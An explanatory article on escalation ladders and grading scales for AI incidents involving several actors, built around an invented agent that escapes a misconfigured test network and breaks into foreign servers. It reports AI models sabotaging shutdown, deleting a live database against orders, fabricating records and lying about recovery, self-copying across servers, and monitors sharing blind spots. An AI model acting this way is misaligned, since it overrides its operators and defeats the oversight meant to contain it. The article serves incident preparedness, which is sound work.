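# Escalation ladders and decision points in AI incidents involving several actors

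## What escalation ladders, incidents and decision points are

An escalation ladder is an ordered list of increasingly serious stages of a crisis, or of increasingly severe responses to it. The American strategist Herman Kahn made the idea famous in 1965 as a way to think through how a dispute between nuclear powers could grow into war. Researchers in AI governance now use related ideas for AI incidents, which are events where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. An incident can start inside one company and later involve other firms, national authorities and foreign governments.

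In an invented case, a company is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own with tools such as a browser and a command line. The test is a hacking exercise against a dummy machine on a closed network, but an engineer has misconfigured the network. During the night, the agent finds a way onto the internet and breaks into a server belonging to a logistics firm in another country. It reads a few files but damages nothing.

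By morning four parties have choices to make. The developer's staff see traffic to an address they do not recognise, and can stop the test at once or let it run while they identify the address. The logistics firm sees an intruder but no sign that it is software. It can disconnect the server and lose a day's shipments, or keep watching. The cyber-security authority in the developer's country, if anyone calls it, must decide whether to warn other companies that use the same testing tools. The logistics firm's government knows only that someone in a rival state has broken into a company in its territory. It can ask for an explanation, protest or retaliate.

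Each of these is a decision point, a moment at which a named actor must choose whether to act, wait, tell others or hand the matter to a higher authority. The actors have different information. The developer can learn the cause quickly but cannot see what happened on the victim's side, while the victim can see what happened there but cannot quickly learn the cause. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of escalation criteria to ten AI incidents and variants of them. They concluded that for most types of incident, almost no one but developers can see the early signs, and developers have the least institutional incentive to report them.

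Stopping the test and disconnecting the server are both forms of containment, because they keep the incident from spreading whether or not anyone has found the cause. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare rapid and flexible containment measures. Attribution takes longer, since it means establishing which system caused the incident, which person or organisation was behind that system, and whether anyone intended the result. The developer in the example may settle all of this within an hour, while the foreign government may need weeks and may not believe what the developer tells it about intent. In one incident that Gomez and colleagues examined, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project, and neither the agent's operator nor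 the underlying model had been identified.

Some decisions can be made in advance. A threshold is a stated level of harm, capability or spread at which the required response changes, and a tripwire is an observable event that shows the threshold has been reached and triggers an agreed action. The developer could have set its threshold at any access to a machine outside the test network, with a firewall alert as the tripwire and an automatic halt as the action. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) explain that AI developers' "if-then commitments" use tests for dangerous capabilities as tripwires, so nobody has to predict when a capability will arrive. They want governments to prepare in the same way. Before an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers, for example, a state should know who would detect it, which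 agency would be responsible, whom to consult and which legal powers could stop it. They also warn that disagreement over where a threshold lies or whether a system has crossed it can block joint action. Developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm a crossing.

### Kahn's ladder

In *On Escalation* (1965), Kahn set out a ladder of 44 rungs. The lowest is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, according to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965). The highest is "spasm war", in which a country fires its whole arsenal. Six thresholds divide the rungs into seven groups. The historian Lawrence Freedman, quoted in Prospect, counted almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons after their first use at rung fifteen.

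Kahn included so many rungs to challenge the assumption that escalation, once begun, could not be stopped before disaster. If a nuclear war could pass through dozens of stages, it could also stop at one of them. At every rung the parties have options, some obvious and some obscure, and must make a decision before escalation continues. Kahn thought accidental annihilation was unlikely and worried more that nations would choose to escalate. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022), they have understandable reasons to do so. An actor whose existence is at stake may find backing down more dangerous than going on, and an actor that is losing at the present level may find it riskier to stay there than to move up.

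The ladder was a device for study and training. Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* calls it a "scenario generator" that connects a minor Cold War incident with some kind of aftermath. A planner picks a starting dispute and an end state, then works out what would have to happen in between. Kahn did not claim that real crises would follow his order, and he warned against treating the ladder as a rigid template. An equally useful metaphor in the same description is a department store elevator with seven floors, each offering options of varying intensity. An elevator can also pass a floor without stopping. Later critics went further than Kahn and objected, as Arms Control Wonk (2009) did, that this literature relied heavily on rational choice.

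### Recognisable limits and types of escalation

Kahn's rungs show where a conflict could stop, and the economist Thomas Schelling worked on what would make it stop there. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he argued that limits in war tend to hold when both sides can recognise them without negotiating. A river or a national border can serve as such a limit, and so can the difference between using a type of weapon and not using it at all. Either side can check a rule of "no gas", but a rule that allowed some gas would invite argument about how much, where and against whom. The limit need not be the fairest one or the most sensible in military terms, so long as each side can see it and expects the other to see it too.

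In the invented case, the edge of the test network is a limit of this kind, because the agent either touched an outside machine or did not. A rule against "unreasonably aggressive" testing would give the developer and the victim no clear line to agree on. The foreign government, however, may care about whether the incident was a company's mistake or a state's operation, which is hard to tell from abroad.

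A conflict can escalate by becoming more intense, which strategists call vertical escalation, or by drawing in new actors, which they call horizontal escalation. If the agent had also deleted the logistics firm's records, the incident would have become more intense. If it had read a few files at ten more firms, or if the foreign government had summoned an ambassador, the incident would have spread to more parties without increasing the damage at any one of them. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. By this definition, one side can escalate without knowing it, because the threshold may exist only in the other side's mind.

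Escalation also varies with intent:

- Deliberate escalation is a step that an actor takes knowing that it raises the stakes. The foreign government retaliates with an intrusion of its own.
- Inadvertent escalation is a step that an actor takes on purpose without realising that others will see it as crossing a line. The developer wipes and rebuilds its test machines to make them safe, and the foreign government concludes that it is destroying evidence.
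- Accidental escalation follows from an event that nobody in authority chose, such as the misconfigured network.

The 2022 debate over a no-fly zone in Ukraine shows how hard it can be to judge a step before taking it. Supporters in the United States presented the zone as a humanitarian measure without substantial risk. The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* recounts that policy think tanks and NATO leaders rejected it because supporters underestimated how hard it would be to control escalation once units came under enemy fire. Supporters did not want a wider war, so if the zone had led to one, it would have been inadvertent.

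### Incidents, near misses, emergencies and crises

The most widely used definition of an AI incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. Its expert group and member governments deliberated for more than 18 months. OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which at least one AI system causes harm, directly or indirectly, because of how people developed or used it or because it malfunctioned. Four kinds of harm count:

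- injury or harm to the health of people
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" when the harm is only potential. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) grades actual harm from incident through serious incident to disaster, and potential harm from hazard to serious hazard.

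A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Under the OECD's definitions it is a hazard, but the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts it as an incident, which it defines as an "alleged harm or near-harm event". The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), which records a closed-door session of 36 experts in London, describes this as a split between damage-centred and concern-centred definitions. Requiring proven damage means missing early warnings, while counting every concern produces more reports than anyone can use. Most statutes define incidents narrowly.

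Older safety regimes partly avoid this dilemma. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts as an incident any event that triggers a reactor's protection system or its emergency core cooling. An operator can check whether either system started without estimating how close the plant came to disaster. American accident investigators also require reports of some aircraft malfunctions that hurt nobody. A comparable AI rule could require a report every time an agent is halted automatically.

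One case that Gomez and colleagues studied shows why near misses are worth counting. Security researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, the digital keys that let software act on an account. Little harm followed, so a record focused on damage would show almost nothing, even though attackers with the same access could have done a great deal of harm.

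"Emergency" and "crisis" have less settled meanings. Nguyen, writing for The Future Society in 2025, distinguished AI incidents, emergencies and crises, and proposed making crisis preparedness a goal of governance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) uses "emergency" to mean roughly a catastrophic outcome. *The World Is Not Ready for an AI Emergency*, an opinion article in Global Business Outlook, defines an emergency as an extraordinary event that risks severe cross-border harm and exceeds any single country's capacity to respond, even if people only suspect that AI is involved.

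The terms can be read as a progression from incident to emergency to crisis, with the exact boundaries left open. An organisation can handle an incident under its ordinary procedures. An emergency threatens severe harm soon and calls for urgent action, usually with outside help. In a crisis, the response is failing to keep up, and leaders have to make decisions that no plan prepared them for. The invented case is at most an incident when the developer's staff arrive in the morning. If the two governments misread each other, it could become a crisis by the evening even if the agent does nothing more.

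### Loss of control

The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, reserves "loss of control" for extreme cases in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Many authors also use the phrase for less extreme cases. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) collects definitions that require only that human oversight fails to constrain a system adequately, and others that centre on systems that actively undermine control. It also reports a proposal to rate cases on two scales, severity and persistence.

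They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they treat it as always relative to who holds it and at what level. A firm can therefore lose control because an AI system disrupts its work, even if the system gains no control over anything, and systems far short of superintelligence can cause this. The logistics firm loses some control under this definition when it has to disconnect its server, although nobody in the example has lost control by the standard of the International AI Safety Report, since the developer can end the agent's process with one command.

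The difference matters in practice because "loss of control" also appears in rules about when to act. Gomez and colleagues list loss of developer control among the events that should go straight to international coordination. Two governments that agreed to such a rule but defined the term differently would expect coordination to begin at very different times.

### Stages of an incident and stages of a response

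"Escalation ladder" can mean a ranking of how bad an incident has become or a ranking of what people do about it, and writers on AI often switch between the two meanings. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024), a Washington think tank, classifies crises by a state's relative ability to respond, so a catastrophic event is one that requires the highest levels of state response. This is a reasonable way to compare disasters afterwards, but it gives little help to an official at the time, who needs to know how bad the event is to decide how much to do. It also means that an event a large state could manage can count as a catastrophe in a small one.

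Gomez and colleagues rank the severity of harm separately from the response. Severity is one of several inputs to their framework, which assigns each incident one of three responses: escalate, if it needs international coordination; alert, if it calls for shared information or support; and discard, if it needs no international response. Severity and response can therefore differ widely. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is escalated even before anyone has been harmed. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin was discarded because no one had confirmed that AI played a part. The agent in the invented case did no damage, but its escape would be escalated directly if it counts as loss of developer control.

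China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into phases of prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. These phases follow one another in time in both small and large emergencies, so reaching a later phase does not mean that the situation has become worse.

An incident can become more serious without anyone deciding anything, but the response escalates only when someone decides to raise it or a tripwire does so automatically. A graduated response, a planned series of increasingly severe measures, makes these decisions explicit by requiring separate authority for each measure. Kahn had little need to rank the seriousness of an incident separately from the level of response, because his rungs were mostly acts of states, and in a confrontation between two states one side's response is the next stage of the other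 side's crisis. No state carried out the break-in at the logistics firm, but if the foreign government retaliates, its response becomes a new stage of the crisis that the developer's government has to answer.

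## Levels for grading an AI incident

The invented break-in runs from a misconfigured network to a possible diplomatic protest without natural breaks. People divide such a sequence into levels to describe it quickly and agree beforehand what to do at each point. A level is usable during an incident if it has an observable entry condition, a named assessor who decides whether events meet it, and a consequence, meaning that somebody does something different once the condition is met. For example, access to any machine outside the test network could be an entry condition, but it would achieve little if the developer, the victim and the regulator each waited for another to declare the level, or if everyone carried on as before after the declaration.

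### Warning levels for loss of control

In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a scale for the risk of losing control of AI systems. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapted it from "indications and warning", a method from Cold War intelligence work for anticipating missile launches and troop deployments. In their version, an indicator is a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an indication is documented evidence that an AI system has shown it. They propose seven indicators:

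- Scheming is the covert pursuit of misaligned goals while appearing aligned. Missing or inconsistent reasoning traces can point to it.
- Manipulation means finding and exploiting vulnerable users or weakly supervised settings. In one experiment, models learned to target susceptible users even when these made up only 2% of the total, and behaved properly with everyone else.
- Deception is the systematic creation of false beliefs in people, by misstatement or omission.
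- Self-preservation covers avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition means seeking networks, permissions, data or human help beyond what the operator allowed. Unusual network connections and permission requests reveal it.
- Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. An agent that always found a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin.
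- Model and behaviour drift is the gradual loss of a system's alignment over repeated deployment.

The levels depend mainly on where these behaviours appear and how often. The scale has six steps, because the five warning levels sit above a baseline of zero:

- Level 0 (baseline): AI systems operate normally, and nobody has observed an indication in research, testing or deployment.
- Level 1 (low): indications appear only in research or controlled evaluations.
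- Level 2 (medium): isolated incidents occur in deployed systems, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- Level 3 (high): several incidents in deployment follow a consistent pattern, two or more indicators occur in the same system, or behaviour that used to be sporadic becomes more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated.
- Level 4 (severe): incidents are widespread, three or more indicators converge in a single case, there is evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm has occurred. Systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms also belong here.
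- Level 5 (emergency): control mechanisms, including containment, have fundamentally failed, corrective measures do not work, and harm is occurring at scale. The level also covers a system that has pursued misaligned objectives on its own, with effects cascading through connected systems or critical infrastructure.

Most of these conditions describe AI systems in general, much as Britain's terrorism threat level describes the country rather than a particular bomb. A single incident is evidence about the level, so the scale needs some adaptation to grade one. A case from 2025 shows the difficulty. An AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after its operators had told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. As an isolated and quickly contained incident, the deletion fits Level 2. But Tkeshelashvili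 and colleagues find three indicators in the incident (deception, self-preservation and scheming), which is more than Level 3 requires. With the concealment and the lost data, it also meets three of the four conditions in the first part of Level 4, and the wording doesn't specify whether all four are required.

Counting indicators can also mean counting the same evidence more than once. The fake records are one piece of behaviour, but they support all three indicators. Some indicators are also easier to observe than others. A network log can show an unauthorised connection, but a finding of scheming requires a judgement about what the system was trying to achieve.

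The scale does not specify who assesses the level or how to respond at each one, although it is meant to help companies and officials agree on responses before a threshold is crossed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the world's current level. They warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and that at the highest levels there may be too little time between detection and intervention to contain them. An early-warning scale is therefore most useful at Levels 2 and 3, but the conditions for those levels are the hardest to tell apart.

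### Degrees of loss of control

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, grades outcomes instead of warning signs. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They rated those 12 on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the system from doing more and halting the process it has already started. Interrupting the harm does not include repairing damage already done.

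The two measures give three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. An example is a shopping agent that bought an item when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest one.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. In one scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people manage to take the systems offline.
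- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues took the line between deviation and bounded loss of control from a 2011 United States government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion (about $1.4 billion adjusted for inflation). Eight of the 12 scenarios fall between this line and existential catastrophe, and the other four are extinction scenarios. Because none falls below the line, they argue that deviation should not count as loss of control. The deleted database, one of their examples of deviation, is therefore in the lowest category of their scale, which is based on damage, but arguably near the top of the other scale, which is based on signs of what may come.

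They converted damage into a score from 0 to 100 with a logarithmic formula:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Stix and colleagues give a cost of $550 trillion, their figure for extinction, a score of 100, and a cost of $1.4 billion a score of 62. Every tenfold increase in cost adds just under seven points. They used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, reasoning that harm that takes longer to stop usually costs more. Every scenario therefore scores the same on both measures, and the graph cannot show an event that is severe but easy to stop. They acknowledge that severity and persistence can differ, but consider them nearly equivalent for the scenarios they plotted.

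The boundaries are meant as a shared vocabulary, not exact limits. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the work, recommends different legal obligations and operational responses for each degree. It argues that treating all three alike risks overreacting to minor failures and preparing too little for serious crises.

### The International Nuclear Event Scale

The nuclear industry has had a common scale since 1990, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency created what is now the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, Levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and Level 0 is for events of no safety significance. The IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* describes each level as about ten times more severe than the one below. Energy Encyclopedia's *International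 Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* cautions against reading the steps as fixed multiples, since only some of the criteria are quantitative.

Assessors consider three areas separately:

- People and the environment: how much radioactive material escaped, and how much radiation people received.
- Radiological barriers and control: how far the barriers that hold radioactive material in place have failed.
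- Defence in depth: how far the layers of measures for preventing accidents failed to work as intended, even if nobody came to harm.

An event's rating is the highest level it reaches in any area, so a low level in one area does not offset a high level in another. The third area lets the scale cover near misses, but it can raise the rating no higher than Level 3. With an AI version, graders could similarly assess what harm occurred, whether the system got out of its test environment, and how many safeguards failed.

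INES makes each participating state responsible for rating events in its own territory, and almost 80 have appointed a national officer to do so. IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User’s Manual* (2008) gives these officers guidance and examples. The ratings are deliberately not used to trigger an emergency response. IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014) advises against using them this way because responders must act to protect people before anyone can rate the event. American nuclear plants instead use a separate set of four emergency classes, from "unusual event" to "general emergency".

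A state can issue a provisional rating when details are missing and later explain how the final one differs, according to *The International Nuclear Event Scale*, a page from Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA). The Fukushima accident of 11 March 2011 showed how long it can take to reach the right level. Japanese officials announced Level 4 on 13 March and raised three of the reactors to Level 5 on 18 March, by which time French and Finnish authorities had already suggested Level 6. Japan moved to Level 7 on 11 April, partly because it now rated the reactors together as a single event, although they had melted down within days of the tsunami. Dalton (2012), in *INES ‘Did Not Play Its Part’ In Fukushima-Daiichi Communications*, reported that participants at a conference heard that the scale had failed as a communications tool during the accident and that the IAEA was preparing guidance for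 severe accidents.

| Scale | What it grades | Evidence needed | Who could apply it during an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning levels 0–5 | The general risk of loss of control, with each incident as evidence | Behaviour that matches the seven indicators, how widely it occurs, and any harm | No assessor named. A developer could judge its own system, but judging a pattern takes reports from many companies |
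| Deviation, bounded and strict loss of control | The outcome of an event or scenario | An estimate of total damage and of how hard the harm is to stop | No assessor named. A government could make a rough estimate, with great uncertainty until the damage is known |
| INES levels 0–7 | A nuclear or radiological event | Releases and exposures, the state of barriers, and failures of safety measures | The state where the event occurs, through a provisional rating |

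### One incident graded three times

In a variant of the invented case, the agent finds passwords on the logistics firm's server and uses them to read files at ten more firms. It damages nothing. The test ends on schedule at four in the morning, and the agent stops. After that, only what people know about the event changes. The developer's staff notice the outside traffic at eight.

By hour 2 they have traced it to a single address at the logistics firm and confirmed that the agent is no longer running. The warning levels put behaviour in controlled evaluations at Level 1 and isolated incidents in deployment at Level 2, but have no rule for an evaluation that reaches a real company. A cautious assessor would choose Level 2. The incident looks like a deviation on Apollo's scale.

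On day 2 the ten other firms report logins from the same source. The staff find a three-hour gap in the agent's log that matches the time of the break-ins, and they suspect that the agent erased the entries. If they are right, the incident involves deception as well as unauthorised resource acquisition, and it meets a condition for Level 3. It reaches Level 4 if the assessor accepts concealment alone as sufficient. Nobody yet knows whether the agent left a program running at any of the 11 firms. Bounded loss of control is unlikely, but the assessor cannot exclude it.

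By week 2 investigators have established that the log stopped because a disk was full, and they have searched all 11 firms and found nothing left behind. The clean-up has cost $6 million, which scores 46 on Apollo's formula, far below the line for bounded loss of control. Only one indicator remains. The incident returns to Level 2 if the assessor counts the 11 break-ins as one incident, but it could stay at Level 3 if they count as several incidents with a consistent pattern. Counting related events as one can also raise a rating, as it did for the reactors at Fukushima. A scale needs a rule for how to count related events before an incident starts.

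The evidence on day 2 supported the assessor's choice of a high level. A developer could make later corrections easier by publishing each level as provisional and stating the time and the main uncertainty, for example, "Level 3 as of noon on day 2, pending an explanation of the missing log". Without such a label, a later reduction can look like an attempt to play down the incident, and assessors may hesitate to assign a high level early.

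### One score or several

A single level can also rank incidents in an order that doesn't help responders. Suppose an AI system controlling a chemical plant causes an explosion that kills four workers and destroys equipment worth $300 million. Operators disconnect the system within a minute, and no other plant uses it. In a second incident, an agent copies itself onto 40 rented servers, and the number of servers doubles every day. So far it has cost its victims $20,000.

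The explosion scores 58 by cost and the copying agent scores 29. Both are below Apollo's $1.4 billion line, but only the agent can still be stopped from doing much more harm. After ten more days of doubling, it would be on about 41,000 servers. Stix and colleagues' estimates cover the whole outcome of a scenario, so the agent would be rated as more serious under their method if the assessor knew its eventual cost, but nobody knows that cost during the incident.

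An AI scale could grade an incident by the highest of several criteria, as INES does. If spread were one of them, the copying agent would receive a high level despite the small damage so far. But people who saw only the final number could not tell whether there had been deaths at one plant or a program was multiplying across the internet. Deaths at a plant require rescue workers and investigators, while a multiplying program requires cloud providers that can shut down servers.

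Separate scores for harm so far, spread, and whether anyone can stop the system would keep information that a single level leaves out. An assessor could also mark one score "unknown" and still fill in the others. On day 2 of the invented case, the developer could have reported no known damage, 11 affected firms and unknown containment. The other firms would then have known to search their machines, which they could not have learned from "Level 3" alone.

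Grading an incident with separate scores takes time because each score needs its own evidence, and the developer, the victims and the authorities may hold different parts of it. Three scores with five steps each produce 125 combinations, far more than any emergency plan can cover, and officials may argue over one score while the incident grows. Ministers also need a short answer about whether they must act immediately.

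A workable compromise is to choose the first response immediately, based on the highest score or on containment being unknown, and to send the separate scores with it. Recipients can then adjust the response without first agreeing on an overall level. Containment is often unknown in the first hours, so this will produce some false alarms. The first response should therefore take little effort and be easy to reverse.

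## How an incident spreads from one organisation to many

A grade describes an incident at one moment. To judge where it might go next, responders also need a model of how trouble passes from one organisation to another. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, uses the term "chain of harm" for the series of events between the deployment of an AI system and the harm that follows. A chain that begins in a company's test environment and ends in an international crisis can have five steps. At each step, the incident travels along something that many organisations share:

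1. The system leaves its permitted boundary, often with the help of credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open accounts. An agent with a working login can go wherever that login is valid, including places its developer has forgotten about.
2. It affects a third party. Cloud services make this easier because unrelated firms rent computers, storage and login systems from the same provider. One stolen administrator's key may open the systems of many customers.
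3. It outlasts the first attempt to contain it. A common model can cause this. If the same model runs the agent and the software that watches it, the monitor may overlook exactly what the agent gets wrong. Other firms that use the model have the same weakness, so halting one copy does not protect them.
4. It crosses a border. Markets can carry it across within a day: when a port or a payment company stops work, customers abroad lose goods or money, and investors sell shares in similar firms elsewhere.
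5. It provokes reactions that add harm. Public alarm leads customers to empty their accounts and companies to disconnect services that were working properly. A government may retaliate because it has mistaken an accident for an attack.

The order of the steps can vary. In the invented case, the logistics firm is in another country, so the agent took the second and fourth steps with a single break-in.

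Some incidents skip the chain. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) compares AI incidents to fires. Some start small and spread, like an untended campfire in a dry forest, while others involve a wide area almost immediately, like a blaze at an industrial plant. The five steps describe the first kind. A faulty update to a model that thousands of companies use is closer to the second, because it reaches all of them at once.

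Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life. He draws on Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling leaves little spare time or capacity to notice and correct an error. Companies are now adding fast-acting AI agents to systems that already had both properties. In a Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five firms reported having mature governance for autonomous agents. Even if some accidents are inevitable, how many will turn into crises is still an open question.

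### The pathway as an event tree

An event tree starts from one event and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, gives a reactor's loss of coolant as an example of a starting event. Each path through the tree is one way the accident could unfold. A related method, fault tree analysis, works backwards from an outcome such as damage to the reactor core, using AND and OR gates to show which combinations of equipment failures, human errors and outside events could cause it.

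For the five-step pathway, the starting event is the system's escape from its permitted boundary. The chance that an escape becomes a crisis is the product of the chances of the other four steps:

P(crisis, given an escape) = p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each of these is the conditional probability that a step happens, given that all the earlier steps have happened. For instance, p₃ is the chance that the first containment attempt fails, given that the system has already affected a third party. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

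| Step | Shared dependency | Chance of this step, given the earlier ones | Chance that an escape gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaves its boundary | Credentials | Starting event | 1 |
| 2. Affects a third party | Cloud services | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3. Outlasts the first containment attempt | A common model | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 4. Crosses a border | Markets | 0.3 | 0.018 |
| 5. Provokes reactions that add harm | Public alarm | 0.2 | 0.0036 |

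The product, 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0036, means that about one escape in 280 becomes a crisis. Four out of five escapes affect nobody outside the company. If the whole industry had 100 escapes a year, these figures would imply a crisis roughly every three years.

### One fault behind several barriers

Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that a single common fault defeats every barrier. An example would be a flaw in a widely used model that helps the agent to break in, blinds the monitors and affects companies in many countries. The probability of a crisis becomes:

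0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0036 ≈ 0.0136

The first term covers the 1% of escapes where the common fault is present, and the second covers the other 99%. The risk is now about one escape in 74, nearly four times as high as before. Almost three-quarters of that risk comes from the common fault, which has no branch of its own in the tree.

This changes which precautions are worthwhile. If the people in charge of the barriers halved all four probabilities, the original product would fall to a sixteenth, but the total risk would fall by only a quarter, to about 0.0102. Halving only the chance of the common fault would cut the total by more than a third.

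Multiplying the probabilities that each barrier fails is sound as long as each probability takes account of everything that has already gone wrong. People usually go wrong by estimating each barrier separately and then multiplying as if the failures were independent. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of an agent's forbidden actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same action 1% of the time. If they run on the same model and have the same blind spots, they may miss the same 10%, in which case the second monitor adds nothing. Testing each monitor separately would not distinguish these two cases.

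Nuclear engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when several components fail because of one shared cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns that these failures can be a major cause of system failure in plants with many backups, citing the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as an example. In later guidance, the NRC tells analysts to group components that are likely to fail together, usually because they are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. By that rule, AI agents with the same underlying model, cloud provider and permissions belong in one group even if they work for competing companies.

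A shared fault can also develop gradually. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct how a typical AI developer runs coding agents internally. In their model, one set of policies shapes the engineers' coding standards, the agent's permissions, the review of its code and the thresholds for alerts. Staff who want to work faster grant exceptions to the permissions, delete alert rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review procedure while the amount of code grows. Each change is reasonable, but they all weaken the safeguards at the same time, until a problem that several barriers should have caught passes through every one. A new model can create a similar gap immediately if the monitors are still set up for the old one. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data,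 so they could not confirm that either process is happening at a real company.

### Growth against response time

An event tree shows whether each barrier holds, but it leaves out how long people take to respond. If the number of affected systems doubles at regular intervals, it follows this formula:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

If the number of affected systems doubles at a steady rate, it reaches N₀ × 2^(t/d) after time t, where N₀ is the starting number and d is the doubling time. Taking twice as long to respond therefore squares the multiplier. With a doubling time of 6 hours, the number of affected systems is 16 times the starting number after 24 hours and 256 times after 48 hours.

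For an incident that starts with 10 systems, the difference is between 160 and 2,560 affected systems. That can determine whether a team can stop the spread. If responders can clean 20 systems an hour, they can barely keep the total from growing at 160, when the incident adds just under 20 more in the next hour. At 2,560 it adds more than 300 an hour, and the same team keeps falling further behind.

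Whether a delay is short depends on how quickly the incident doubles. The monitoring that Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed has a delay of 30 minutes. An incident that doubles every 6 hours grows by only 6% in that time, but one that doubles every 5 minutes becomes 64 times as large. The incident also keeps growing during every later step of the response, so a tool that detects an intrusion in seconds helps little if an executive then takes six hours to approve the shutdown.

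Exponential growth cannot continue for long. The copying agent that starts on 40 rented servers and doubles every day would be on about 43 billion of them after 30 days, several for every person alive. Well before that it would run out of vulnerable machines, valid passwords or money for rent. A more realistic formula includes K, the total number of systems that the incident can reach:

N(t) = K ÷ (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d))

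If 10 systems are affected at first, 1,000 are reachable and the doubling time is again 6 hours, this formula gives 139 affected systems after 24 hours and 721 after 48 hours. The simple formula gives 160 and 2,560. The 24-hour figure is a fair approximation, but the 48-hour figure exceeds the number of reachable systems. As a rough guide, the simple formula starts to overstate growth noticeably once a tenth of the reachable systems are affected. When half are affected, each one passes the problem on at half the original rate.

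The limit can also change during an incident. An agent that steals new credentials may suddenly be able to reach ten times as many systems, and growth that had started to slow would then speed up again. Responders who see growth slow need to find out why before they relax.

### Unsafe control actions and missing feedback

An event tree contains only the branches its author thought of. Carlucci and colleagues give two further reasons for not using one for loss of control. Event trees trace accidents to the failure of individual parts, but harm can also come from the way working parts interact. An event tree also needs a clear starting event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

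System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from control instead of failure. In this method, a controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about its state. Accidents happen when this arrangement no longer keeps the process within safe limits. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe four steps:

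1. Analysts list the losses that they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who can command what and what feedback each controller receives.
3. They take each command in turn and ask how it could be unsafe. Controllers can fail to give it when it is necessary, give it when it is unnecessary, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for the wrong length of time.
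4. They work out why each of these might happen.

In the invented case, applying the third step to the command "stop the test" identifies four possible problems. The developer's staff might never stop the agent because they mistake the outside address for part of the exercise. They might shut down a harmless test on a server that other teams depend on. They might stop the right test only after the agent has copied the logistics firm's passwords. Or they might stop it in time but restart it an hour later, before anyone has repaired the network.

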